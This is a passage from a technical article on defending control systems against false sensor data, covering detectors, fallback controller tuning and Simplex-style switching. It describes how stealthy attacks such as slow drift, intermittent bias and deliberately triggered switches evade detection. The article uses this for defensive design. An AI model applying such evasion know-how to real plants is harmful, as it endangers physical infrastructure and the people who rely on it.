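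| Conditions | Threshold | Largest lasting bias without an alarm | Drop in water temperature, P | Drop in water temperature, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draughts | 0.1 | 0.5 degrees | 0.4 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| Draughts of up to 2 units | 0.4 | 4 degrees | 3.6 degrees | 4 degrees |

Under PI control, the water can fall to its lower limit of 6 degrees with no alarm. Changing the observer gain would not help, because a lasting bias and a lasting draught affect the residual in the same proportion at any gain. Even a threshold of zero would miss a bias that exactly cancelled the draught's effect on the residual, which is the case of identical readings described earlier.

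The threshold also depends on how often large disturbances occur. Many detectors assume that disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. According to *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), these detectors become less accurate when extreme values are more common than that curve predicts. The paper's detector is designed for a family of distributions that fit the recorded data.

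Some false data leaves this residual unchanged. For example, if the air thermometer used by the learned controller described earlier reads too low, the controller overheats the water. But the water warms exactly as the observer predicts from the heater command, so the residual for the water thermometer stays at zero. A safe-set check would catch this attack, because the water reading is still correct. A monitor for a learned controller with several inputs therefore needs both checks, and preferably a separate residual for each sensor.

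### Slow drift

The next table shows when a threshold of 0.4 produces an alarm on the tank under P control if there is no draught.

| How the bias grows | Time until the alarm | Bias at the alarm | Drop in water temperature by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 2 degrees | At the first false reading | 2 degrees | None |
| 0.1 degrees per second | 12 seconds | 1.2 degrees | 0.8 degrees |
| 0.01 degrees per second | 192 seconds | 1.9 degrees | 1.5 degrees |
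| Rises very slowly and levels off just below 2 degrees | No alarm | – | Almost 1.6 degrees |

If a false reading drifts slowly, the observer has time to follow it, so the plant has moved further by the time of the alarm. In the cruise-control tests by Yang and colleagues, detection was also slowest for the frozen speed reading, which began close to the true value.

Newer detectors have not removed this limit. Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025), in *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, compare each state with a weighted average of the samples just before it. They prove bounds on false alarms for intermittent attacks, but they guarantee few missed attacks only when the attacker uses at least a certain energy, a measure of the size of the false data.

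### Adding up small residuals

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test looks for a residual that is small but persistent. It keeps a running total S and updates it with each reading:

S(new) = max(0, S + |y − x̂| − κ)

The allowance κ is slightly larger than the usual size of the residual, so in normal operation the total keeps falling back to zero. If the residual keeps exceeding κ, the total grows until it crosses a limit.

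Suppose sensor noise on the tank produces residuals that average 0.05 degrees in size, with rare peaks of 0.2. A fixed threshold has to be above 0.2 to avoid false alarms, so it can miss a lasting bias of 1 degree. A cumulative-sum test with κ = 0.08 and a limit of 0.5 detects that bias after about five readings. It can still miss a lasting bias of up to 0.4 degrees.

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) made a similar comparison with a chi-squared test, which squares the residual and scales it by its normal variation. For two measured quantities and false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 percent, the upper limit on the state-estimate error from a hidden attack was at least twice as large under the chi-squared test.

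The cumulative-sum test is designed for changes that persist, and *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) shows that attacks with pauses can keep its total low. Other tests look for patterns in the residuals, since ordinary noise is random and false data may not be. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020), such tests detected two attacks on a simulated ground vehicle's speed sensor that did not raise the alarm rate of a cumulative-sum test. The cumulative-sum test caught a third attack that the randomness tests missed, so the methods work best together. Short runs of readings gave faster alarms, while long runs revealed more hidden attacks.

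None of this protects an unstable plant from an attacker who knows its equations. The 2017 comparison found that the estimation error on such a plant can grow without limit while no alarm sounds. One example is the chemical reactor under P control with a gain of 4, using the same observer gain as the tank and a threshold of 0.1. False readings can hold the residual at 0.1 while the reactor moves away from its setpoint at an increasing rate, and after 24 seconds it is outside its 4-degree limit.

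### The time budget

For the fallback to keep the plant within its limits, the switch must happen in time:

detection delay + switching delay < time in which the misled controller can leave the safe set

The right-hand side depends on the plant's state when the attack begins. In the worst case for the tank, false readings cause the controller to turn the heater off during a 2-unit draught. Water that starts at 10 degrees then reaches its lower limit after 4.1 seconds, water at 8 degrees after 2.2 seconds and water at 7 degrees after 1.2 seconds. If the detector needs three readings at one-second intervals and the switch takes another second, the fallback takes over just in time when the water starts at 10 degrees, but too late when it starts at 8 or 7.

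Published detection delays for abrupt attacks are often short, as in the CyFence tests. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (2017), the delay for sensor attacks averaged 0.35 seconds, mostly from waiting for further readings to confirm the alarm. Whether that is fast enough to switch controllers depends on the plant.

*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) turns the budget into a design condition. Let h measure how far the plant is from its limit, and suppose an attacker can control the command for a time η. The plant stays safe if h is at least c when the attack starts and no command can make h fall faster than c/η. The recovered controller then has to bring h back to at least c before the next attack.

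This condition is cautious for the tank because it assumes the fastest cooling anywhere in the permitted range, which is 1.6 degrees per second, at 14 degrees with the heater off in a draught. At that rate, the water would cool through a 4-degree margin in 2.5 seconds. The exact time for water that starts at 10 degrees is 4.1 seconds.

Al Maruf and colleagues demonstrate the method on two simulated vehicles. The rear vehicle has adaptive cruise control, updates its command every 0.1 seconds and must stay at least 2 units of distance behind the front one. BFT++, one of the designs they tested, runs several versions of the control software so that an intrusion crashes at least one of them. In the worst case, the crash comes after two control steps and restoring the software takes two more.

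To survive these four disrupted steps, the vehicles need a gap that is at least 2.8 and widening at a rate of at least 0.1 when the attack starts. The restored controller then needs four normal steps to rebuild the margin. In the simulated attack, the gap shrank by only about 0.11. The required margin is much larger because the condition covers every speed in the model, whereas the simulation started with both vehicles at rest.

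The framework explicitly excludes sensor spoofing. A false reading does not crash the control software, so the two-step detection delay would not apply. The slower drift in the tank example went unnoticed for 192 seconds, or 1,920 steps of 0.1 seconds. The calculation still works for sensor attacks if the designer uses the data check's delay instead and if the fallback has a reading accurate enough to rebuild the margin.

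### False alarms

A lower threshold shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms. *OT-DETECT* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off in a test that adds up evidence over time. The chance of missing an attack for d readings or more is at most δ if

d ≥ [θJ + ln(1/δ)] / c

J is the alarm threshold, θ is a positive constant from the proof, and c is larger when the attack has a clearer effect on the detector's score. With θ = 1, J = 5 and δ = 0.05, detecting an attack with c = 0.5 takes 16 readings, and detecting a subtler one with c = 0.05 takes 160. Raising J reduces false alarms but lengthens both delays.

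A detector that checks the tank every second and gives a false alarm on only 1 percent of its checks will still raise 864 false alarms a day. The harm from each one depends on how much worse the fallback is and how long it stays in control. In the ramp-metering study by Liu and colleagues, total travel time was 18 percent longer under the classical rule than under the unattacked network. If every false alarm put the classical rule in control for ten minutes, one alarm a day would add about 0.1 percent to travel time, and one an hour would add 3 percent.

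An attacker can also set off the alarm deliberately, since an absurd reading is enough to force a switch. The attacker can time the switch for when the weaker controller will cause the most trouble, such as rush hour on a motorway.

Switching to the fallback can itself cause harm. Suppose the tank's learned controller uses the median of three thermometers, and an attacker adds 2 degrees to the reading from one of them. The false reading has almost no effect on the median. If the alarm then triggers a switch to a P controller that uses only the attacked thermometer, the water cools by 1.6 degrees. An alarm should therefore identify the suspect sensor where possible, and the monitor should not switch to a fallback that depends on that sensor.

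### Thresholds that adapt to the danger

When the plant is close to its limits, a late alarm matters more and a false alarm matters less, but a fixed threshold does not account for this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adjust the number of recent residuals that the detector averages. They calculate every state the plant could reach from the last trusted state estimate under any permitted command and disturbance. The detection deadline is the last step before one of those states becomes unsafe, and the detector averages over the number of steps up to that deadline.

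With one reading per second, the tank's deadline allows four readings at 10 degrees but only one at 7 degrees. Averaging four independent readings halves the random noise, so the detector can be more selective while the water is near its setpoint. When the deadline shortens, the detector rechecks older readings with the shorter average so that it doesn't skip any.

The method treats a state estimate as reliable once it has left the averaging period without an alarm. Xu, Chen and colleagues, in *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that a hidden attack may already have corrupted such an estimate. They calculate a range for the true state and periodically verify the estimates used to calculate it. They also point out that an alarm raised before the plant reaches its safety limit can still come too late for a recovery controller to keep the plant from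 crossing it. Their detector uses the highest threshold that leaves enough time for recovery, to minimize unnecessary switches. The calculation assumes a linear plant and has to finish within one control step.

In earlier work, *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koley, Adhikary and Dey, 2021) used reinforcement learning to choose the threshold. Three networks were trained together on a simulated vehicle that follows a set path. One network injected false data, another set the threshold and the number of readings for a chi-squared test, and the third took over control after an alarm if the vehicle had left its preferred operating region.

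The detector set its threshold to 12 when there was no attack and started at 1 when there was. It had a detection rate of 0.91 against the strongest attack the first network produced, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.04. A fixed threshold of 12 would have missed many of the false readings. However, the test used the same attacking network as the training. The alarm also came before the vehicle left its preferred region, so the recovery controller never had to act.

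The false-alarm rate would also be a problem in practice. Koley and colleagues describe it as a share of all alarms, but their formula gives the chance of a false alarm at each check. By that formula, a vehicle that takes ten readings a second would have a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average, far too often to switch controllers at every alarm.

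## Tuning a fallback controller for use under attack

Engineers tune a controller for daily running to follow its setpoint closely and cancel disturbances quickly. The strong response this requires is suitable because almost every deviation in the readings is real. A fallback controller only has to keep the plant within its limits, but it has to do so using readings that may be false. If it responds strongly to a false deviation, it pushes the plant away from its setpoint.

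### The gain of a proportional fallback

The tank example used so far does not show the whole problem, because its loop stays stable at any gain. If the thermometer instead reports each temperature 2 seconds late, the loop under P control becomes unstable at a gain of about 8.5.

The table compares three gains on this tank with delay. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The last column gives the worst case for a bias that varies over time, ignoring the heater's limits.

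| Kp | Final shift per degree of constant bias | Final drop in a 2-unit draught | Gain margin | Largest shift per degree of varying bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 degrees | 1.0 degree | 8.5 | 0.50 degrees |
| 4 | 0.80 degrees | 0.40 degrees | 2.1 | 1.46 degrees |
| 8 | 0.89 degrees | 0.22 degrees | 1.06 | About 23 degrees |

A lower gain reduces the effect of a false reading but weakens the response to a real draught. The highest gain, Kp = 8, brings little benefit even without an attack. When a 2-unit draught starts suddenly, the water cools by 0.44 degrees before it recovers, compared with 0.52 degrees at Kp = 4. The loop at Kp = 8 is also very vulnerable to attack. If a false signal rises and falls about every 7.5 seconds, in step with the loop's own oscillation, its effect grows from cycle to cycle. An attacker who exaggerated every deviation by 7 percent would make the loop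 unstable.

To choose a gain, let M be the largest deviation the plant can tolerate, D the largest disturbance and B the largest constant bias. The plant settles within its limits if

K Kp (B − M) ≤ M − K D

For the tank, M is 4 degrees. If draughts stay within 2 units but the bias can reach 5 degrees, Kp must be at most 2. If the bias stays within 1 degree but draughts can reach 8 units, Kp must be at least 1.33. If the bias can reach 5 degrees and draughts 8 units, no value of Kp works, and the tank needs a sensor that the attacker cannot reach. The condition covers only the settled temperature, so a designer should leave a margin for overshoot. At Kp = 4, a sudden bias of 1 degree shifts the water temperature by 1.04 degrees before the shift settles at 0.8 degrees.

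A gain of Kp = 1 is a reasonable choice for the tank's fallback. In a 2-unit draught, it keeps the water above 6 degrees with a constant sensor bias of up to 6 degrees, while Kp = 4 tolerates a bias of only up to 4.5 degrees. However, the lower gain gives less protection against severe weather. With a true reading, the fallback can withstand a draught of 8 units at Kp = 1 and 14 units, the most the heater can counter, at Kp = 4.

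### Unstable plants need a minimum gain

The chemical reactor needs a gain above 1 to stay at its setpoint and, with the same 2-second delay, a gain below 7.2. Between those values, a higher gain reduces the errors from both sensor bias and disturbances. Raising Kp from 2 to 4 cuts the shift per degree of constant bias from 2 degrees to 1.33, and the effect of a 2-unit disturbance from 2 degrees to 0.67.

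The advice for the tank is therefore wrong for the reactor, whose fallback should respond as strongly as the delay safely allows. At Kp = 4, an attacker could destabilize the reactor by making every deviation look less than a quarter of its true size, because the controller would then respond too weakly.

### P, PI or PID

A PI controller cancels a lasting draught but follows a constant bias in full, while a P controller only reduces both. With K = 1, the worst final error on the tank is

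(D + Kp B) / (1 + Kp) under P control, and B under PI control

At any gain, P control is better than PI control when B is larger than D and worse when B is smaller. If the bias can reach 5 degrees and draughts 2 units, a P controller with a gain of 1 limits the error to 3.5 degrees, while a PI controller allows 5. If the bias can't exceed 0.5 degrees, perhaps because a second thermometer would expose anything larger, the P controller limits the error to 1.25 degrees and the PI controller to 0.5. On the reactor, PI control always has the smaller final error, subject to the earlier caveat about varying biases.

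Integral windup, which prolonged the effects of the ten-minute attack described earlier, is another argument for P control. Standard windup protection shortens the recovery by stopping the integral from growing once the heater reaches a limit, but a frozen reading can still drive the heater to that limit.

Umsonst and Sandberg found that integral action makes a controller's internal state harder for an attacker to estimate. An attacker needs to know that state to stay hidden, and can try to learn it by running a copy of the controller on intercepted readings. Without integral action, the copy matched the real controller almost perfectly within 300 seconds. With it, the attacker's estimate had still not converged after 30 minutes, even with a more elaborate method, because the effect of the integral's starting value does not fade. This advantage is more useful for a main controller than for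 a fallback, which usually takes over after something has already raised suspicion.

Derivative action is harder to justify. Skogestad and Grimholt (2011), in *The SIMC method for smooth PID controller tuning*, recommend it mainly for plants whose second lag is longer than their delay. Their filter limits the derivative's amplification of fast signals to a factor of ten. With that filter and a gain of 4, a false jump of 2 degrees initially demands a change of 80 heater units, compared with 8 without derivative action. A jump of 0.25 degrees is enough to switch the tank's heater from its normal setting to full power or off.

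Some plants need derivative action. If the command sets an acceleration, as in a simple model of a vehicle, a P controller acting on position alone makes the plant oscillate indefinitely. A fallback for such a plant needs speed information, preferably from a separate, protected speed sensor rather than from the slope of a suspect position reading.

### Limited and leaky integrators

A designer who wants some integral action can cap its contribution. If the integral is allowed to add or remove at most 2 heater units, it can still cancel the usual draughts completely. Under attack, the capped integral does no more harm than an extra 2-unit draught. With the reading frozen at 9 degrees, a controller with Kp = 4 ends up at 16 units of heat instead of 20.

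A leaky integrator gradually forgets old errors:

u = u₀ + Kp e + Ki I

I′ = e − φ I

The leak rate φ sets how fast the integral term decays, and φ = 0 gives ordinary integral action. Once the loop has settled, the controller behaves like a P controller with a gain of Kp + Ki/φ. For example, Kp = 1, Ki = 0.1 and φ = 1/30 per second give a settled gain of 4. On the delayed tank, a constant bias or a draught then has the same final effect as under P control with Kp = 4, but the gain margin is 7.8 instead of 2.1. However, the controller reacts more slowly, and a sudden 2-unit draught cools the water by 0.84 degrees before it recovers to 0.4 degrees below the setpoint.

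In *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems*, Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues (2017) studied this controller for generators that share a grid but measure its frequency separately. If each generator uses pure integral action, even tiny differences in measurement bias prevent the grid from settling. The same would happen in the tank if it had two PI-controlled heaters whose thermometers differed by 0.1 degrees. The two readings could never both equal the setpoint, so one heater's command would keep rising and the other's would keep falling until a heater reached its limit.

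A leak removes this conflict but leaves a small lasting frequency error, which the designer can make as small as necessary by reducing the leak. Weitenberg and colleagues studied ordinary faults such as clock drift, but an attacker can choose a much larger bias. A leak also removes the secrecy that Umsonst and Sandberg observed, because the error in an attacker's copy of the integral shrinks over time, by almost two thirds every 30 seconds when φ = 1/30.

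### Filters and limits on the command

Filtering the reading protects the actuator more than the plant. For the fast false signal in the earlier example, which barely changed the water temperature, a filter with a time constant of 2 seconds reduces the heater's swing from ±8 units to ±0.4. The filter still passes a lasting bias. It also adds lag, which on the delayed tank lowers the gain at which the loop becomes unstable from 8.5 to 7.1.

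Limits on the command are more effective on a stable plant. The fallback can have a narrower command range than the main controller because it does not need to warm the tank quickly. The range of 8 to 12 units described earlier would suit the tank's fallback if draughts stayed within 2 units.

A rate limit slows the effect of a false reading. In a 2-unit draught, a false reading that turns the heater off brings water at 10 degrees to its lower limit in 4.1 seconds. If the heater's output can change by only 0.5 units per second, this takes 12 seconds. The same limit also slows recovery when the fallback takes over near the edge of the safe set. Where only cold is dangerous, the designer can limit how fast the heater turns down but not how fast it turns up. On an unstable plant, a rate limit may prevent the controller from correcting a deviation that is already growing.

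### Moving the setpoint

Process engineers often run a plant slightly inside a limit and call the distance the back-off. Skogestad and Grimholt note that tight control reduces the back-off a plant needs. When the sensor readings are doubtful, however, looser control can be the better choice.

| Kp | Back-off with a true reading | Back-off with a bias of up to 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 degree | 3.5 degrees |
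| 4 | 0.40 degrees | 4.4 degrees |
| 8 | 0.22 degrees | 4.7 degrees |

These figures allow for a 2-unit draught. If only the lower limit of 6 degrees matters, a fallback with Kp = 4 needs a setpoint of at least 10.4 degrees, and u₀ has to rise by the same amount in heater units. The temperature could then reach 14.8 degrees in the worst case, which is acceptable only if overheating merely wastes energy. If the upper limit of 14 is just as strict, no setpoint works at Kp = 4, because the limits are too close together. At Kp = 1, the original setpoint of 10 leaves half a degree to spare on each side.

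A plant with several controlled quantities needs a margin for each, because changing the controller can move the danger to a part of the plant that previously had enough margin. In Umsonst and Sandberg's experiment, the most damaging hidden attack targeted one heater when the controller lacked integral action and the other when the controller included it.

### Adapting a standard tuning rule

Skogestad's SIMC rule gives a simple starting point for choosing the gains. An engineer changes the actuator setting by one step and records the plant gain K, the time constant τ and the delay θ. The PI settings are then

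Kp = τ / [K (τc + θ)]

Tᵢ = the smaller of τ and 4(τc + θ)

The engineer chooses only τc, the desired closed-loop time constant. For tight control, Skogestad and Grimholt recommend setting τc equal to the delay. On the tank, that gives Kp = 2.5, Tᵢ = 10 seconds and a gain margin of 3.1. They found the rule within 10 percent of the best possible PI performance for the same robustness, except on plants that are almost pure delay. *A simulation- and model-based approach to PI control pairing and tuning* (2026) applied the rule to a simulated cement plant, keeping the recommended τc in three loops and adjusting it in the others.

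The rule also sets a lower limit on the gain, equal to the change in command needed to cancel the disturbance divided by the largest deviation the plant can tolerate. For a 2-unit draught and a limit of 4 degrees, the minimum gain is 0.5, which corresponds to τc = 18 seconds. The rule therefore allows any τc from 2 to 18 seconds. Its derivation assumes a perfect measurement, so the choice of τc does not account for false readings.

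For a fallback on a stable plant, an engineer can make the following changes:

- Choose τc nearer the slow end. On the tank, 8 seconds gives Kp = 1.
- Use the worst disturbance that the fallback has to survive, not the everyday one, and check the result against the bias condition given earlier.
- Drop the integral term, cap it or make it leak, unless disturbances are a greater threat than bias.
- Keep the first reaction within the actuator's range. A false jump of 5 degrees moves the heater by 5Kp units at once, so a gain above 2 would drive it to a limit.

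The engineer should then test the result on the real plant, because a tuning rule may not perform as designed if the plant differs from the model it assumes. *Closed-Form PI and PID Tuning of All-Pole Plants up to Third Order* (2026) reports that an older rule designed to give no overshoot produced 9.3 percent overshoot on a plant more complicated than the rule assumes.

### Designing gains for performance and security together

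Hashemi and Ruths (2019), in *Co-design for Security and Performance*, treat this compromise as an optimization problem. They consider an attacker who falsifies sensor data without ever triggering an alarm. They calculate an outer boundary around all the states to which the attacker can drive the plant, then choose the gains that make this region as small as possible. Minimizing the region alone gives a useless answer, setting the gains to zero and disconnecting the sensors, so they also require a minimum level of performance when there is no attack.

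Performance here means how strongly ordinary noise disturbs the plant's output, so lower is better. In the paper's numerical example, the best possible value was 1.57, and the plant without feedback scored 10.19. The secure design was allowed up to 8.75 and scored 6.91. The controller's own gains barely changed, but the observer's largest gains fell from about 1 to about 0.1, so the controller relied more on its model and less on the sensors. The method assumes the plant is stable without feedback, so it can't be used for the reactor.

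An observer does not avoid the compromise on a plant with one sensor. Suppose the tank's P controller, with Kp = 4, uses the estimate from the observer in the previous section. Reducing the observer gain from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers the shift from 0.64 to 0.4 degrees per degree of constant bias, but a 2-unit draught then cools the water by 1.2 degrees instead of 0.72. Using the reading directly with Kp = 0.67 gives the same final values as the observer gain of 0.1, because S and T still add up to 1.

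Having several sensors gives the designer more freedom, because different combinations of readings can produce the same command in normal operation. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) uses this freedom to rewrite an existing controller without changing its normal behaviour. In a simulation of four connected tanks with one false sensor, the rewritten controller protected two of the tanks better and the other two worse, so someone still has to decide which parts of the plant matter most.

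### What the fallback can share with the learned controller

Reinforcement learning can also tune a PID controller, which raises the question of whether the learner should set the fallback's gains. Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of tuning on a real pump-fed water tank in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*. The policy was the PID formula, so the learner had to set only the three gains and an anti-windup parameter. A deep network was the critic during training, but the finished controller was an ordinary PID loop that an engineer could read.

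Training took about 40 minutes on the tank, with no simulation beforehand. The table compares the average of three learned tunings with SIMC (τc about twice the delay) and a commercial automatic tuner. The sensitivity peak is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency, so a lower value means a more robust loop.

| Tuning method | Accumulated error after a setpoint change | Settling time | Sensitivity peak |
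|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 39.3 | 127 s | 1.32 |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 215 s | 1.25 |
| Accutune III | 54.1 | 160 s | 1.41 |

The learned gains tracked the setpoint best, while SIMC gave the most robust loop. The reward included only tracking error and changes in the command, so training did not favor gains that handle false readings well. Although gains chosen this way are sensible for daily operation, they are a doubtful choice for a fallback.

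Lawrence and colleagues also stored a set of PID gains known to keep the tank stable. Their software could switch to these if the learned gains tracked the setpoint too poorly. This protects against a bad training run, but a constant sensor bias would probably not trigger the switch, because integral action brings the false reading to the setpoint and the tracking looks perfect. Switching would not correct the water level either, since the controller would still use integral action and the same sensor.

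The stored and learned gains also passed through the same control program on a desktop computer, so an intruder there could have changed both. *Stable but Unsafe* (2026) examines this kind of tampering in systems where an AI agent sends gains to a controller. An attacker can alter the gains so that they pass a stability check but cause a dangerous overshoot. On the delayed tank, a gain of 8 would pass such a check.

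A fallback can share its formula with the learned controller and start from gains that a learning program found offline. An engineer should check those gains against the plant's limits, using both true and false sensor readings, and store them where neither the learner nor its computer can change them. If the gains keep adapting while the plant runs, false data can change them through the learner before the fallback takes control.

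## Handing control over and back

A fallback with well-chosen gains can still do harm if it takes over badly or hands control back too soon. On the tank, a switch goes through four steps:

1. The learned controller drives the heater. The fallback computes its own command in the background, but the heater does not act on it.
2. The monitor trips, after either a safe-set check or a data check.
3. In the next control period, the heater takes its command from the fallback.
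4. The water moves to the temperature that the fallback holds. With a gain of 4, it covers 95 percent of the distance in 6 seconds, and with a gain of 1 in 15 seconds.

A P controller could stay off until it is needed, because it uses only the latest reading, whereas a PI controller, a filter or an observer needs a history of readings. Running the fallback all the time also lets engineers detect a failure in it before they have to rely on it.

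### The jump in the command

Suppose a false air-thermometer reading has made the learned controller run the heater at its maximum of 20 units, and the monitor trips when the water reaches 12 degrees. The P controller, with a gain of 4, sets the heater to 10 + 4 × (10 − 12) = 2 units, a drop of 18 units in one step.

A heater can tolerate a sudden switch between controllers, but some systems cannot. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pacemaker with two controllers, one set to 65 beats per minute and the other to 120. Switching suddenly between them could make the patient dizzy.

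The jump is also unnecessary after a false alarm. If the learned controller is holding the water at 10 degrees in a 2-unit draught, it is supplying 12 units. The error is zero, so the P controller's command is only 10. Bumpless transfer removes this jump by adding an offset to the new controller's command. The offset starts at the difference between the old command and the new one, here 2 units, and fades to zero. The water still settles at 9.6 degrees, but the heater's output changes smoothly.

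A PI controller needs more care because its integral term keeps running while the controller is idle. Suppose the learned controller lets the water rest at 9.9 degrees. With an integral gain of 0.4, the idle integral term grows by 0.04 units per second, or 144 units in an hour, so a switch would send the heater straight to its maximum. Integrator tracking prevents this by pulling the integral term, J, toward the value that would reproduce the command actually in use:

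J′ = Ki e + (u_applied − u_PI) / T_t

Here u_PI is the command the idle controller would give, and T_t sets how fast u_PI follows the command in use. With T_t = 1 second, the two commands differ by only 0.04 units in this example. The same term protects against windup when the PI controller is active, because it also acts when the heater cannot deliver the commanded output.

### When a smooth transfer is dangerous

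Bumpless transfer assumes that the old command was reasonable. If an attack produced it, a smooth transfer prolongs the attack.

Suppose false data have made the learned controller turn the heater off during the 2-unit draught, and the monitor trips when the water is at 7 degrees. After a hard switch, the fallback, which has a true reading, applies full power and the water starts to warm at 1.1 degrees per second. If the monitor instead blends from the old command to the new one over 10 seconds, the water falls below its lower limit of 6 degrees after about 1.4 seconds and cools to 5.4 before it recovers. The blend would have to take less than about 5.8 seconds to keep the water within its limits.

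Integrator tracking has the same drawback. A PI controller that had been tracking the harmful command would start with no heat and an integral term of −22 units, and the water would cool almost to 6 degrees.

To soften the jump, a designer can start the fade from a command known to be harmless. On the tank, u₀ = 10 units would work, since it is enough to warm water at 7 degrees slightly despite the draught. Full bumpless transfer is better suited to returning control to the learned controller, because the command being replaced then comes from the trusted fallback.

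### Two stable loops can be unstable together

Even when each controller keeps the plant stable on its own, switching between them may not. Take a vehicle whose command sets its acceleration, with p its distance from a target position and v its speed. Both controllers use the rule

acceleration = −k p − 0.2 v

but the learned controller behaves as if k were 4, and the gentler fallback has k = 1. Under either one, the vehicle swings back and forth around the target, and the swings shrink by half about every 7 seconds.

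The vehicle can swing further and further from the target if the learned controller acts while it moves toward the target and the fallback acts while it moves away. From a standstill 1 metre out, the learned controller pulls the vehicle hard, and it passes the target at 1.84 metres per second. The fallback then brakes so gently that the vehicle stops 1.59 metres away on the other side. Each swing takes 2.3 seconds and is 59 percent larger than the last, so after ten swings the distance is about a hundred times what it was at the start. A monitor would produce this pattern if it handed control to the fallback whenever the vehicle passed the target too fast, and handed it back whenever the vehicle stopped.

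If neither controller has a memory, the tank's state is a single temperature. When both controllers always move that temperature toward the setpoint, any mixture of the two does as well. A PI controller adds a second state variable, its integral, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, give conditions that rule out such growth if the switching is slow enough. Each loop needs its own Lyapunov function V that falls at a minimum rate while the loop is in charge:

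V′ ≤ −2λ V

At a switch, the analysis changes from one function to the other, and the value may rise by at most a factor μ. If each controller stays in charge for a time τ, V changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most μ e^(−2λτ). This is below 1 if

τ > ln μ / (2λ)

For the vehicle, V = (v + 0.1p)² + (k − 0.01)p² satisfies the first condition with λ = 0.1, and μ is about 4. The dwell time, the minimum time between switches, is therefore about 7 seconds. The unstable pattern switched after only 0.8 and 1.5 seconds.

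Hespanha and Morse proved that a system can stay stable through a few quick switches between controllers if the average switching rate over any long period is low enough. They also showed that hysteresis can keep the rate low. In their design, a supervisor replaces the current controller only when another one's error score is better by a set percentage. This limits switching because one score takes time to overtake the other by that much, even when the readings are noisy.

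They warn, however, that a fixed dwell time can let some nonlinear plants diverge, because the supervisor has to leave a bad controller in place until the time is up. In a fallback design, the dwell time should therefore apply only to the fallback, so that the monitor can remove the learned controller at any moment.

The tank also needs a delay before control returns to the learned controller, to limit wear on the heater. In the earlier Simplex example, the attacked learned controller kept proposing zero heat, and the monitor checked each command separately. Without a delay, the fallback takes over for one second in every two or three, and the heater keeps jumping between off and full power. The water stays within its limits, but the heater wears out. If the fallback first has to warm the water to 9 degrees, each cycle lasts about 7 seconds. The switching still never ends, because the learned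 controller is still receiving false data.

### A switching rule for a delivery robot

The switching rule has to fit the particular system, as Nesti and colleagues note. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) shows how to derive a rule with a dwell time. The paper's wheeled robot delivers parcels along a pavement 2 metres wide, so it must stay within 1 metre of its planned path.

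They trained the learned controller on data from three conventional ones. The fallback used pure pursuit, a geometric rule that steers toward a point on the path, here 1 metre ahead. They limited its speed to 0.5 metres per second. To find where the fallback was reliable, they ran 1,190,700 simulations from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths. Within the region where the fallback always brought the robot back to the path, the robot strayed at most 0.681 metres from it. They subtracted 0.05 metres from that maximum, the farthest the robot can travel in one control period, and kept only the states from which the deviation stayed below 0.631 metres.

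The monitor switches to the fallback as soon as the robot leaves this smaller region. It switches back only if the robot is inside the region and the fallback has been in control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations.

The researchers then ran each controller 30 times on a simulated 70-metre course with right-angled turns. They had deliberately made one version of the learned controller bad by stopping its training early.

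| Controller | Average distance from path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, fully trained | 0.305 m | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Learned, training stopped early | 1.092 m | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.164 m | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Simplex with the fully trained controller | 0.182 m | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Simplex with the badly trained controller | 0.198 m | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |

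Simplex kept both learned controllers within the 1-metre limit, which neither managed alone. But the largest distance was 0.936 metres, well above the 0.681 metres predicted in the design. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the sharp turns, which the random paths had not covered, so staying within the limit was partly luck.

The combination was also barely faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed farther from the path. The long dwell time is a likely reason. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot covers 6.2 metres during the dwell time of 12.45 seconds. That is most of a straight section of 7.5 or 10 metres, and then the robot reaches the next turn. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time so that the learned controller drives more often. On a gently curving course, where the fallback was hardly needed, Simplex matched the fully trained controller's speed. The danger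 in these tests came from poor training, and the monitor always had the robot's true position.

### When to end the fallback's turn

The original Simplex design disabled the main controller after a dangerous command until someone re-enabled it by hand, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). This is a sensible default because an unchanged controller will fail again in the same conditions. However, the plant may then run at the fallback's lower performance for hours or days.

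After an attack, normal-looking readings are weak evidence that the danger has passed. The intruder may have paused, or may be sending false data that the monitor cannot detect. The intruders in Lviv may have been inside the network for nine months before they acted, so a minute of normal readings is little evidence that an intruder has left. If the monitor always hands control back after a minute, an attacker can wait and strike again, and each time the learned controller acts on false data for another few seconds.

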